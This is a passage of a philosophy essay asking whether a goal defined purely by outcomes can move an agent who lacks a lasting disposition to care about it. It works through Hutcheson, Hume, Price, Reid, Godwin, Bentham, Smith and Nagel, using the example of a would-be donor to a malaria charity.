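# Can an objective defined by outcomes motivate an agent without a standing disposition?

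## What does it mean for an outcome to motivate an agent?

Some goals are simply states of the world, such as fewer deaths from malaria or the greatest possible happiness. The best-known moral theory built on a goal of this kind is utilitarianism. John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) states its principle as "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Since the eighteenth century, critics have objected that such a goal cannot motivate anyone by itself. They argue that people who lack a lasting tendency to care about it, such as benevolence, can agree that the goal is excellent and carry on as before. Some defenders reply that seeing what is best can motivate a person who did not care beforehand. Others reply that no caring is needed beyond wanting the goal, or that they were offering a test of right action, not a motive for it. The two sides often misunderstand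 each other because "motivate" can mean several different things.

A person can accept that an act would do the most good and still not do it. For example, Ada has £1,000 to spare and accepts that giving it to a malaria charity would do more good than any other use of it, but she doesn't give it.

### What an outcome-defined objective leaves out

An outcome-defined objective is a goal specified only by which states of the world are better or worse, regardless of how anyone brings them about or from what motive. Let V(give) be the value of everything that follows if Ada gives the money, and V(keep) the value of everything that follows if she keeps it. Ada accepts that V(give) > V(keep). This comparison includes her feelings only as consequences (she might enjoy having given), and it leaves open whether she has any tendency to give.

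Consequentialism is the view that what is right depends only on how good the consequences are. PhilPapers' *Varieties of consequentialism* breaks it into two steps: rank the outcomes, then make the moral status of acts depend on the ranking. Utilitarians rank outcomes by happiness or welfare, but the structure allows any ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist because it judges acts only by their consequences. An objective like this can be exact even if nobody has it, since someone could work out the goat-maximising act for every person alive and still find nobody inclined to do it.

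Decision theorists also rank outcomes. They use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how a particular agent ranks them. A utility function inferred from Ada's behaviour would rank keeping the money above giving it. V ranks giving it higher, so using the word "utility" for both obscures the difference that the critics have in mind.

Now suppose Ada does give. The criterion of rightness is what makes her act right. For a consequentialist, it is right because nothing else she could have done had a higher value. Her decision procedure is how she decided what to do. She may have compared charities on a spreadsheet, followed a rule of giving something every spring, or copied a well-informed friend. Her motive is what moved her to give, which could have been pity, a sense of duty or the hope of impressing a colleague.

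Most consequentialists never proposed that people work out the effects of every act on every person for all time. The common complaint that utilitarians must do this confuses the criterion for judging acts with the procedure for choosing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with investing, where total return makes a stock investment good, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules, even though those who judge each act by its own consequences give rules no place in the criterion. He adds that this combination can cause problems.

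The distinction between the criterion of right action and the motive for acting is just as old in the utilitarian tradition, as Steven Sverdlik documents in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*. Some critics took utilitarians to require that everyone always act for the general interest. Mill answered that they "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". In his example, a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment.

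If Ada gave to impress her colleague, the money reached the charity and her act was right by the consequentialist criterion, but the fall in malaria deaths played no part in motivating her. She would have given the £1,000 to a donkey charity if her colleague had been fond of donkeys. For the *outcome* to have moved her in the sense at issue, she must have had an intrinsic desire for it, which means wanting it for its own sake and not merely as a means to something else. She could have had this desire and also cared about her colleague's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a similar example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

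### Reasons, desires and dispositions

"Ada has a reason to give" can mean that something counts in favour of her giving (a normative reason) or that something moves her to give (a motivating reason). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be what moves her. But a corrupt minister might be moved by the profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company stands to make, which doesn't count in favour of the tax.

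Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Motivation* shows that a motivating reason can exist without a normative one, and vice versa. A man who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief has a motivating reason, supplied by that belief, but only thinks he has a normative one. If he also fails to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate him because he doesn't know about it. Ada, by contrast, knows that her gift would protect children from malaria, which counts in favour of giving, but she still hasn't given the money.

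Philosophers who write about reasons often use "motivating reason" more strictly, to mean the consideration in light of which a person acts. In that usage, a desire or an emotion is not itself a motivating reason. If Ada gives out of pity, her motivating reason is that the gift will protect children, and her pity is why that fact moves her. The dispute over dispositions is about states like her pity. Two people can believe the same consideration equally and differ in whether it moves them, and critics of outcome-defined objectives want to know what that difference consists in.

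Being motivated by an outcome may partly mean having a desire that is not always active. A standing desire persists even when inactive, while an occurrent desire is currently active in thought or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he buys any. For most of that time the desire is inactive, but it occasionally leads him to think about skates or visit a shop. Ada might likewise have a year-round desire for fewer children to die of malaria but feel it only when an appeal arrives in the mail.

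An occurrent desire can also be outweighed. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may long to be in bed the whole time. So we cannot infer that Ada does not want to give from the fact that she does not give. She may have no desire that giving would serve, or a dormant one, or an occurrent one that is weaker than her desire for a new bicycle.

A standing disposition, in the broad sense, is a lasting tendency to act, feel or attend in certain ways under the right conditions, and an agent has it even when it is not active. Two sorts matter here, and one involves much more than the other.

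The means-taking disposition is the minimal tendency to do what one believes will achieve what one wants. If Ada wants fewer malaria deaths and believes that a bank transfer will bring that about, she has some tendency to make the transfer. The belief is necessary. According to Sverdlik, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, observed that a motive works only together with beliefs, so a man who wants to please God will do whatever he believes God wills. The disposition does not depend on which outcome a person wants. A donor, someone saving for a bicycle and an embezzler all have it to the same degree.

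A character disposition, such as kindness, loyalty, affection for a particular person, or a habit, involves more than a tendency to take the means to whatever one happens to want. Mill described a "habitual disposition" as "a bent of character" from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to arise. Ada's kindness would make her notice the appeal on the doormat. If she had once worked in a district with malaria, loyalty to the people there might keep her giving after the charity had dropped out of the news. A habit of giving every spring would lead her to give even in a year when she felt nothing.

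### Four questions in one

With these distinctions in hand, "Can an outcome motivate an agent without a standing disposition?" divides into four questions.

1. Can a standard move anyone merely by being correct?
2. Can judging an outcome best move someone who had no prior desire that it would serve?
3. If a person must want the outcome, is the wanting itself the disposition?
4. Does wanting the outcome suffice to achieve it, or does a person need character dispositions as well?

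A claim about what would be best cannot motivate an agent just by being true. If giving to the charity would already have been best before Ada had heard of it, that fact did not move her then. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the general argument in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), using a story by Henry James in which a family insists that young Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If the family is right, the claim that he has a reason to enlist is true now, while he has no inclination to do so, and would be equally true on the day he enlisted. Its truth therefore cannot by itself explain why he acts in one situation and not in the other. Explaining his action takes what Williams called a "psychological link", and the obvious candidate is that Owen comes to *believe* the claim.

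Any standard of right action, even a correct one, likewise has no effect if nobody has grasped or adopted it. This holds even on the view that gives goodness the most power to motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) discusses J. L. Mackie's reading of Plato, according to which Plato believed that knowing the Good ensures that people pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. But only people who know the Good respond in this way, which is why Plato's rulers need such a long education.

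People can conform to a standard they have never heard of. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Sverdlik quotes, pointed out that a man who digs or spins to put money in his purse adds to the general stock of goods. He acts as utility would require, but his motive is the money, not general utility. Consequentialists often make a similar point about procedures by saying that the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers need not think about those laws before a shot. The comparison can mislead, though, because the ball has to obey the laws of physics, while a standard of rightness does not compel Ada in that way. If critics mean only that correctness is not a force acting on people, consequentialists can agree without changing their view, because a criterion of rightness is not a claim about what moves people to act.

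A judgement, at least, is something in Ada's head. Her judgement that giving would be best combines a factual belief about what the charity can do with £1,000 and a verdict that the resulting state of the world is better. The belief doesn't seem to motivate her by itself, just as believing that an antibiotic would cure an infection doesn't move someone who has no wish for the cure. Philosophers disagree about whether the verdict can motivate her by itself. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, every action needs a desire as well as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this probably still the dominant view and lists Michael Smith and Peter Railton among its supporters, and Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon among its opponents.

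Some opponents hold that a moral belief can move a person directly. Others hold that the belief produces a desire, and that the two then move her together. On the second account, Ada would come to want to give *because* she had judged it best. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that many anti-Humeans grant that normal action requires a desire, but deny that the desire must exist before the judgement. The question is therefore mainly whether the desire must be prior to the judgement, and showing that some desire precedes every action would not answer it.

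If Ada does have to want fewer malaria deaths before anything happens, whether that desire is already the disposition the critics demanded depends on what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act, but rival theories tie it to pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning. A desire may also be brief. Ada might see a poster on a bus, want very much to help, give the £1,000 from her phone before her stop and never think of malaria again. She would have wanted the outcome and been moved by it, but it is much less clear that she would have had any *standing* disposition beyond the ordinary tendency to take the means to what she wanted for those ten minutes.

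Achieving an outcome may take more than wanting it. Ada might sincerely want fewer deaths for years and still put off the transfer, forget it, or spend the money on something else. Mill wrote that people often choose the nearer good from "infirmity of character", though they know it is less valuable, and he held that utilitarianism could attain its end only through the general cultivation of nobleness of character. One could reply that a person who wants the outcome enough will treat her own unreliability as another obstacle and set up a standing order with her bank. How far such arrangements can replace kindness, loyalty or habit is partly an empirical question. It is also separate from the question of how motivation begins, since a philosopher could think that judgement alone can get Ada to make her first gift and still doubt that it will keep her giving.

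## Why did Hume and his successors say that usefulness alone moves no one?

British moralists of the early eighteenth century disagreed about what moves people to act well. Some followed Thomas Hobbes and traced every action to self-love. The rationalists held that virtue consists in conforming to reason, and that reason can therefore move people to be virtuous. Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher who later taught Adam Smith at Glasgow, rejected both views. He thought that people want others to be happy for its own sake, and that reasoning could not have given them that desire. He made this case in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), the second treatise in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*. The treatise already contains much of what later critics held against outcome-defined objectives.

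### Hutcheson on exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson distinguishes two kinds of reason for an action. An exciting reason is a truth about the action that moves the agent to do it, as when a man who loves luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth that makes us approve of the action, as when we approve of a soldier risking his life in a just war because it helps to preserve his countrymen. Someone can have one kind of reason without the other, because people often do things they don't approve of and fail to do things they approve of. Ada, for example, has a justifying reason to give, but it doesn't move her to do so.

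Hutcheson argued that every exciting reason, meaning a reason that moves someone to act, presupposes an affection, which is a desire or a lasting concern for someone's good or harm. A person who acts calmly has some end in view, and to have an end is to want something. He sorted these wants into self-love, benevolence, malice and (if it is possible) a desire for one's own misery. A truth about an action can then move a person only by linking the action to something that one of these affections makes him want. A lover of luxury can explain that he wants wealth for the sake of pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. If he always had a further reason, he would want each thing only for the sake of the next, in an infinite series, and would have no ultimate end.

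He could correctly reply that he has an instinct to seek his own happiness, but the instinct moves him, rather than his knowledge that he has it. Hutcheson compared this to rhubarb, then a common medicine. The proposition that rhubarb strengthens the stomach is true, but the rhubarb has this effect, not the proposition.

Hutcheson then applied the argument to the public good. Some rationalists thought that the happiness of a thousand people must excite more desire than the happiness of one, because it is more happiness. Hutcheson answered that this moves only someone who already wants other people to be happy. A man with "no desire of Heaps" will not start piling up stones when he hears that a hundred are more than one. Hutcheson treated "It is best that all should be happy" in the same way, by asking for whom it is best. If it is best for the agent, the reason appeals to his self-love. If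 it is best for everyone, it appeals to his concern for everyone. Saying that God wants the public good does not help, because people still need a reason to adopt God's ends, and fear of misery and gratitude to a benefactor both rest on instincts too.

Ada's judgement that V(give) > V(keep), like the judgement about the stones, is a judgement that one quantity is larger than another. She could work it out correctly without wanting more of whatever V measures.

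Hutcheson thought most people had a good deal of benevolence, but he denied that benevolent people usually aim at the greatest sum of happiness. Someone can help a friend without acting out of love for the species, just as someone who wants grapes does not want them as a contribution to his lifetime total of pleasure. The idea of a total is still useful to people who care about others, because it suggests larger goods they would not otherwise have thought of. The desire for a larger good can then check a conflicting desire for a smaller one.

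Modern anti-Humeans exploit a gap in this argument. A rationalist can grant that every end comes with a want but deny that the want came *before* the judgement. The regress doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people want some things for their own sake, and they could have come to want those things by understanding what they are.

### Hume on utility as a tendency

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued at length that usefulness is a large part of what people praise in one another. But he also argued, in an appendix on how much of moral judgement comes from reason, that usefulness alone moves no one.

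Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, allowed that reason has plenty to do. Nothing else can tell us what an action or a trait of character will lead to, and the answer is often hard to find. Justice is a difficult case, because a single just act may do harm while everyone benefits from the general practice. But however well reason does this job, he thought it could not by itself produce approval or blame. "Utility is only a tendency to a certain end," he wrote. His argument runs as follows:

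1. To call an action useful is to say that it tends to bring about some end.
2. Someone completely indifferent to the end will be just as indifferent to the means.
3. Reason tells us which actions lead to which ends.
4. So if we prefer useful actions to harmful ones, we must also have some feeling about the end.

He identified the feeling as concern for the happiness of mankind and resentment of their misery, and called it humanity.

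This passage is about approval and blame, so it applies even to a spectator who isn't going to do anything. Hume turned to action later in the appendix. In his example, a man exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask him why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason. Like Hutcheson, Hume concluded that people must want something for its own sake, because it agrees with human feeling. He added that reason, "being cool and disengaged, is no motive to action" and only directs an impulse that a person already has.

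In the appendix, Hume asserts this last claim more than he defends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* finds three arguments for it in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The first is that reasoning can compare ideas, as in mathematics, and trace causes and effects. But mathematics doesn't move anyone who has no use for the answer, and learning that A causes B doesn't concern us if we care about neither. The second is that only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so reason cannot resist a passion unless it has an impulse of its own. When reason seems to restrain us, the restraint often comes from a passion so calm that we mistake it for reason.

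Hume's remaining argument rests on a difference between beliefs and passions, not on observing people. He held that a belief is true or false because it represents something, as a copy represents an original. A passion, he thought, represents nothing, so reason can't produce or remove it by finding it true or false. On this view, Ada makes no mistake of reason in preferring a bicycle to the lives of strangers unless her preference rests on a false belief, for instance that the charity is a fraud.

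Hume's survey of reasoning is persuasive about the cases it covers, since nobody is moved by a causal fact alone. But it covers every case only if all reason does is compare ideas and trace causes, and his rationalist opponents thought reason could also recognise that an end was worth pursuing. His argument about copies would rule that out if it worked, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that interpreters disagree about how the argument goes and whether it is sound. Modern defenders of the Humean theory of motivation have looked for better arguments.

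### Why repay a loan?

In the *Treatise*, Hume had posed a harder problem, about a virtue that people plainly do practise. The argument of Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, starts from a claim about praise:

1. When we praise an action, we are really praising the motive behind it, and the action is only a sign of that motive.
2. So an action is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous motive.
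3. Suppose this motive were the wish to do what is virtuous. The action would then have to be virtuous already, before anyone could do it for that reason.
4. But by step 2, it is not virtuous until it has a virtuous motive. The explanation goes round in a circle.
5. So some other motive must come first.

We blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. If parents had no such affection, Hume thought, they could not have a duty to look after their children. He allowed that a person can act from duty alone. A man who feels no gratitude may still do grateful things, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. But he can do this only because gratitude is a common motive in other people and they admire it.

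The motive also has to last. In another passage of the *Treatise*, quoted in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), Hume says that a virtuous action must depend on "durable principles of the mind", and that an action that comes from no constant principle does not count in morality. He therefore requires a standing disposition of character.

Hume then supposed that someone had lent him money for a few days and now wanted it back, and he asked what motive he had to return it. An honest person in a settled society can answer that he cares about justice and hates dishonesty, and Hume thought this answer satisfactory for someone brought up to feel that way. But a person without that upbringing would ask what makes repaying honest, and answering "the wish to be honest" would again be circular. So Hume looked for a motive that does not already involve honesty.

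Hume rejected self-love, the obvious candidate for the motive to honesty, because people would then stop being honest whenever honesty no longer served their interests, and because self-love left to itself is the source of injustice.

Hume had three objections to the idea that people repay loans out of concern for the public interest. First, repaying debts serves the public only because people have already established rules of property, so concern for the public cannot explain how the rules began. Second, a loan may be secret, as when the lender is hiding his wealth and wants the money back privately. The public then has no stake in what the borrower does, because nobody else learns from his example, but he still ought to pay. Third, people who pay their creditors and keep their promises are seldom thinking about the public. Hume called the public interest a motive "too remote and too sublime"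 to affect most people, especially when it opposes their own interests.

The remaining possible motive for repaying a loan was kindness to the lender, but Hume gave cases where kindness would not move the borrower to repay, even though he still owed the money. The lender might be the borrower's enemy, or a vicious man whom everyone has reason to hate. He might be a miser who will never use the money, or a debauchee whom it would harm. The borrower might need it for his own family. Hume added that a man's property is protected against everyone, while most people feel no particular kindness towards him.

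Hume concluded that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions. He did not think it was arbitrary, since any inventive species that needed property rules as badly as we do would come up with them.

The circle is not an objection to an outcome-defined objective, because a consequentialist rejects its first step. If returning the money is right because of its effects, its rightness does not depend on the borrower's motive, so he can see that it is right and return it for that reason. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, made a similar reply in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He argued that the goodness of an action considered by itself depends on whether it ought to be done, while the goodness of the person who does it depends on why he does it. A person can then be good because he did what he saw he ought to do.

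This reply does not refute Hume's objections to public interest as a motive, because they are claims about what people are like. A person could accept them all and still believe that the best outcome is the test of right action.

### Does anyone love mankind?

Hume denied in the *Treatise* that there is any "love of mankind, merely as such". If people had a strong natural love for everyone, the public interest would not be such a remote motive. He knew that a stranger's suffering can upset us, but he attributed this to sympathy, which works when someone's misery is brought close and described vividly. We feel sympathy for animals too, so he did not think it showed a special affection for human beings.

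He also argued that a universal love would have effects we don't see. Sexual attraction shows itself directly, and it also strengthens our response to a person's beauty, wit or kindness. If we loved human beings as such, that love should likewise strengthen our response to their good qualities, so that a good quality would attract us more than a bad one of equal degree repelled us. Hume thought experience showed otherwise. He granted that an Englishman in Italy is glad to meet another Englishman, and that we might love any human being we met on the moon, but he explained this by the stranger having something in common with us that few others nearby have.

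The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting picture of human nature as one of "limited generosity", in which people are both selfish and kind, and much kinder to their families and friends than to strangers.

The *Enquiry*, published eleven years after that part of the *Treatise*, sounds warmer. In its conclusion, Hume says that everyone has "some spark of friendship for human kind". Even if it were too weak to move a finger, he wrote, it would still give us a "cool preference" for what helps mankind over what harms it, other things being equal. It matters because so many people share it. Ambitious men compete and don't care about each other's success, but this shared feeling makes them approve of the same characters and actions, however distant, so they can build a common moral language on it. Conversation and company then strengthen it, much as crowds strengthen other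 emotions, and so does the desire for a good reputation.

The two books need not contradict each other. The *Treatise* denies that we have a passion for human beings as such that is strong enough to explain honesty. The *Enquiry* concedes a standing concern for everyone's good, but that concern may be too weak to make us act, so it would hardly explain honesty. The *Enquiry*'s description closely fits Ada, who prefers that children not die of malaria and approves of people who help, but doesn't send any money. A real but weak concern for strangers may explain both her approval and her inaction.

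Hume also considered the possibility that he was wrong about humanity, and that people could approve of something for tending to promote an end they did not care about. He called this absurd, but argued that his account of merit would survive it, since people would still esteem honesty, industry and kindness for being useful or agreeable. So he did not think his standard of merit depended on his explanation of why anyone cares about it.

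### Price and Reid on the understanding

Richard Price, a Welsh dissenting minister and mathematician, gave the most developed rationalist reply. His *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* appeared in 1758 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*, drew heavily on the seventeenth-century Platonist Ralph Cudworth. Price held that moral principles are necessary truths, like those of geometry, and that we grasp them with the understanding.

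Price compared moral truths to those of geometry, and Hume could object that theorems move no one to act. Price's answer was that moral truths differ from theorems in what they are about. He thought that to see that an action *ought to be done* is already to have some inclination to do it, and he found it inconceivable that anyone could see this and remain wholly uninfluenced. Similarly, he thought that a rational being who understands what happiness is will want it, and will see that it is worth having for others as well as for himself. Price accepted that people have instincts such as parental affection, but he thought we need them because human reason is slow and weak, and that a more perfect being could do without them.

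Reid agreed that reason could supply ends, such as a person's good on the whole. Animals and small children want whatever attracts them now, but an adult can look back over a series of pleasures and pains, form the idea of what is good for him over a lifetime, and give up a present pleasure for it. Nobody can want this good without having the idea of it, and he needs reason to form that idea. Reid treated the sense of duty as a second rational principle of the same sort.

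Hume could accept part of this, because an affection can take a new object once reason has described it, just as Hutcheson's benevolent person can come to want a larger good than he had thought of before. Reid's example shows that some desires need reason, but not that reason is enough to produce them, because the adult who plans for his whole life presumably wanted to be happy before he could plan. Price makes the bolder claim that if Ada fully grasps that she ought to give, she must feel some inclination to do so. Her failure to give doesn't refute him, because that inclination may be too weak to overcome her other desires. But he would have to say that a person with no inclination at all hadn't really understood, and a Humean will suspect him of building the desire into the word "understood".

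### Godwin, Parr and a fire at the archbishop's palace

William Godwin gave the dispute's most notorious example in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire at the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, in which a bystander can rescue either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin said the bystander should rescue Fénelon, whose book *Telemachus* would benefit thousands of readers. He gave the same answer if the chambermaid was the bystander's wife or mother. Godwin also thought that people act on their opinions, so someone who really understood what justice required would be moved to do it.

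Many readers were appalled, including Samuel Parr, a clergyman and classical scholar who had been friendly with Godwin. In 1800 he preached a sermon before the Lord Mayor of London on the verse in Galatians about doing good to all, especially fellow believers. Parr accepted that people should wish everyone well, but he argued that they learn to care about others through their families, friends and neighbours, and that no one can feel for the whole of mankind with the same force. He feared that people who tried would lose the attachments that lead them to help anyone.

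Godwin replied in an 1801 pamphlet. By then he had conceded that he had given too little weight to private affections, and he now thought that a person without them would be less active in doing good. He still judged conduct by the greatest good. A father may look after his child out of love, without thinking of mankind, and we can still ask whether his actions are for the best.

This concession changed what Godwin was defending. In 1793, he had expected the judgement about Fénelon to move the bystander into the fire. In 1801, he held that love for particular people supplies much of the motive, and that the outcome is a test of where that love leads. Parr's objection has force against the earlier claim but gives no reason to think the test is wrong. Neither man settled whether someone who loves his wife can apply such a test without loving her less.

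### Bentham's sanctions and Mackintosh's charge

Jeremy Bentham did not rely on a love of mankind to get people to act. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he made the happiness of the community the end that a legislator should aim at, but said that only pain and pleasure can ultimately make a person do anything. He listed four sanctions, or sources of pain and pleasure that give a rule its hold on people:

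- The physical sanction works through the ordinary course of nature.
- The political sanction works through judges and other officials.
- The moral or popular sanction works through what other people think of us and how they treat us.
- The religious sanction works through the hope or fear of what God will do.

Bentham also used a fire to illustrate his four sanctions. If a man's property burns because he left a candle alight, the sanction is physical. If a magistrate ordered the burning, it is political. If his neighbours could have put the fire out but didn't help because they disliked his character, it is moral. If God sent the fire to punish him for a sin, it is religious.

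The sanctions explain how a rule can serve the general happiness when the people who obey it aren't thinking about the general happiness. A thief who fears prison leaves other people's property alone. He needs only the desire to stay out of prison and the disposition to take the means to his ends. Bentham also counted goodwill among people's motives and considered it the one most likely to agree with utility, but he did not want a legislator to depend on it.

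This answer concedes Hume's point about motivation. The usefulness of the law does not move the thief, and he would obey a useless law just as readily if it carried the same penalty. Hume himself had argued similarly at the end of the *Enquiry* that a theory of morals serves no useful purpose unless it can show that a person's duties are also in his interest. Hume's secret loan also remains a problem, because the political and popular sanctions do not deter a borrower who has no religious fears and will never be found out. John Stuart Mill later placed more emphasis on an internal sanction, the pain of a bad conscience, which does not depend on being caught.

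James Mackintosh, a Scottish politician and historian who had also criticized Godwin, thought the utilitarians had confused two questions. In his *Dissertation on the Progress of Ethical Philosophy* (1830), he distinguished what makes actions right from what feelings lead us to approve of them and do them. He accepted that right actions generally promote happiness, but denied that the thought of general happiness should therefore be people's usual motive. He accused Bentham and his followers of inferring the second claim from the first. In his view, people do more good if they come to love honesty and kindness for their own sake than if they focus on the results.

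James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, responded furiously in *A Fragment on Mackintosh*, first published in 1835. He attacked Mackintosh's accounts of Bentham, Hobbes and Joseph Butler, defended his own essay on government, and denied that utilitarians had ever made the mistake. In ordinary life, he argued, people follow rules about kinds of action whose usefulness is already known, and they calculate afresh only when the rules do not settle what to do. If it is useful for people to love honesty, then by the utilitarian standard they should.

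A utilitarian can say all this, as Mill argued, but Mackintosh was right that it needs saying. Neither thought that an action's usefulness would move someone who cared about none of its effects. By the 1830s, they disagreed about which motives people should have and whether the utilitarians had been clear about that.

Hume's objection therefore counts against expecting the test of usefulness to move people by itself, as Godwin did at first, but not against using it to judge right action. Hume assumes a person who is "totally indifferent" to the end, so his objection applies much less to someone who cares about it. If Ada cares whether children die of malaria, Hume's four steps don't show that she also needs kindness, loyalty or any other character trait to be moved. They don't even require her concern to last, so ten minutes of it after seeing a poster on a bus would be enough. Hume's demand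 for "durable principles" came from his account of what we praise in people, and an agent can be moved to act without deserving praise.

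## Can judging an outcome best move someone who did not already want it?

Suppose Ada had never thought about malaria. She reads the charity's accounts, concludes that giving it her £1,000 would be best, and now wants to give. Price would say that her conclusion produced her desire. Hume would say that she already cared about strangers and only learned from the accounts how to help them. Watching Ada wouldn't tell us who was right, because she would have the same belief and desire, and make the same donation, either way.

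Modern philosophers have tried to work out exactly what each side has to claim. Three claims about Ada all look plausible:

1. Her judgement that giving would be best is a belief, so it can be true or false.
2. Anyone who sincerely makes that judgement has at least some motivation to give.
3. A belief cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire, which the person might not have.

If Ada lacks the desire, she could make the judgement without being motivated at all, which the second claim rules out. Michael Smith made this puzzle famous in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he still regards a conflict of this kind as the central problem of metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are.

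Non-cognitivists deny that the judgement is a belief. They think that judging giving best is, roughly, favouring it, so Ada can't make the judgement without already having something like a desire. Externalists deny that the judgement always motivates. David Brink, an externalist, says that he keeps a costly promise because he believes fairness requires it and also wants to be fair. Anti-Humeans deny that a belief always needs a prior desire in order to motivate.

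Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, distinguishes whether moral judgements *always* motivate from whether they are *ever* the ultimate source of motivation. Anti-Humeans need only show that they sometimes are. Price made the stronger claim that everyone who sees what she ought to do feels some pull. Some severely depressed people, and some patients with brain damage, may be counterexamples to his claim, because they seem to judge that they ought to act but feel no inclination to. These cases leave open whether Ada's judgement was the source of her motivation on the day she read the accounts.

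### Does every motive include a desire?

Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gives the best-known modern argument for the Humean side. It relies on direction of fit, which philosophers often explain with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. Suppose a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's own list doesn't match, the shopper should change the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

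Smith's argument has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. Smith explained "fit" in terms of dispositions. A belief tends to disappear when someone sees that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to survive and dispose her to change them. If Ada believed that few children died of malaria last year and also wanted few to die, reading the death toll would end her belief, but she would keep the desire and look for something to do.

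The premise about goals is true if "motivating reason" means the psychological state that explains an action, as Smith intended. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, thinks the dispute over the premise is partly verbal, because some of Smith's critics use the phrase for the consideration on which a person acts. But he also thinks Humeans pay too little attention to the difference between having a goal and taking something as a reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about the radio being on. The man has a goal, but we still can't make sense of what he is doing. We can make sense of Ada's gift because we know what she thinks is good about it.

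Whether the next premise is true depends on what "must" means. If it means that the world *ought* to change, the premise is false when a man's goal is to poison his neighbour. If it means only that the state disposes a person to change the world, the premise avoids this problem, but we then need to ask whether desires are the only states that do this.

Ada's judgement that giving is best might do it too. The judgement would tend to disappear if she learned that the charity was a fraud, as a belief should, and it might also dispose her to give. Smith's definitions allow this, because the judgement would have to fit one fact, whether giving is best, and dispose her to change another, whether she gives. Philosophers call such a hybrid state a "besire". Smith answers that we can always imagine someone who keeps the belief and loses the motivation, so the two must be separate states.

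Swartzer points out that this answer relies on a general test: if someone can be in a state without being motivated, that state is not what motivates them when they are motivated. He argues that desires would probably fail this test too. If a depressed man can want to see his grandchildren but feel no motivation to visit them, the test implies that desires don't motivate people either, which a Humean can hardly accept.

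Even if Smith's argument works, it shows only that Ada has some desire that giving serves when she gives, not that she had one before she read the accounts. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit objected that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled it. Smith, the most prominent defender of a Humean theory, doesn't think the desire has to come first, so he agrees with Price on the question about Ada.

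### Which came first?

Thomas Nagel had already explained why the order matters in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He called desires that come over people, like hunger, unmotivated. He called a desire motivated if the person arrived at it by seeing a reason for it. For example, a hungry man with an empty fridge will want to go to the shop because he has worked out that he can buy food there. Humeans accept this example, since the man was already hungry. Nagel's more controversial claim was that some motivated desires do not depend on any unmotivated desire.

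He granted that whenever a consideration moves someone to act, we can truthfully say that she wanted what she was acting for. But we can say this because the consideration moved her. The desire may therefore result from seeing the reason, so its presence doesn't show that the desire gave the reason its force.

On Nagel's account of prudence, someone who realises she will have toothache next month has a reason to book a dentist now, even if she feels no concern for her future self at the moment. He argued that other people's pain gives her a reason in a similar way, once she recognises she is one person among others who are just as real.

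Nagel also compared the temptation to assume a desire behind every motive with the temptation to assume a belief behind every inference. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. The tortoise accepts this too, then asks for another premise, and this could go on forever. Anyone who reasons must at some point draw a conclusion without adding another premise. Nagel thought that seeing a reason to give could likewise lead Ada to want to give, without any further desire to act on reasons.

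This is a good reply to Smith's argument, but it shows only that Ada's desire could have arisen the way Price would say it did. Hume's account of how it arose fits the facts about her equally well.

### What does reason require of Ada?

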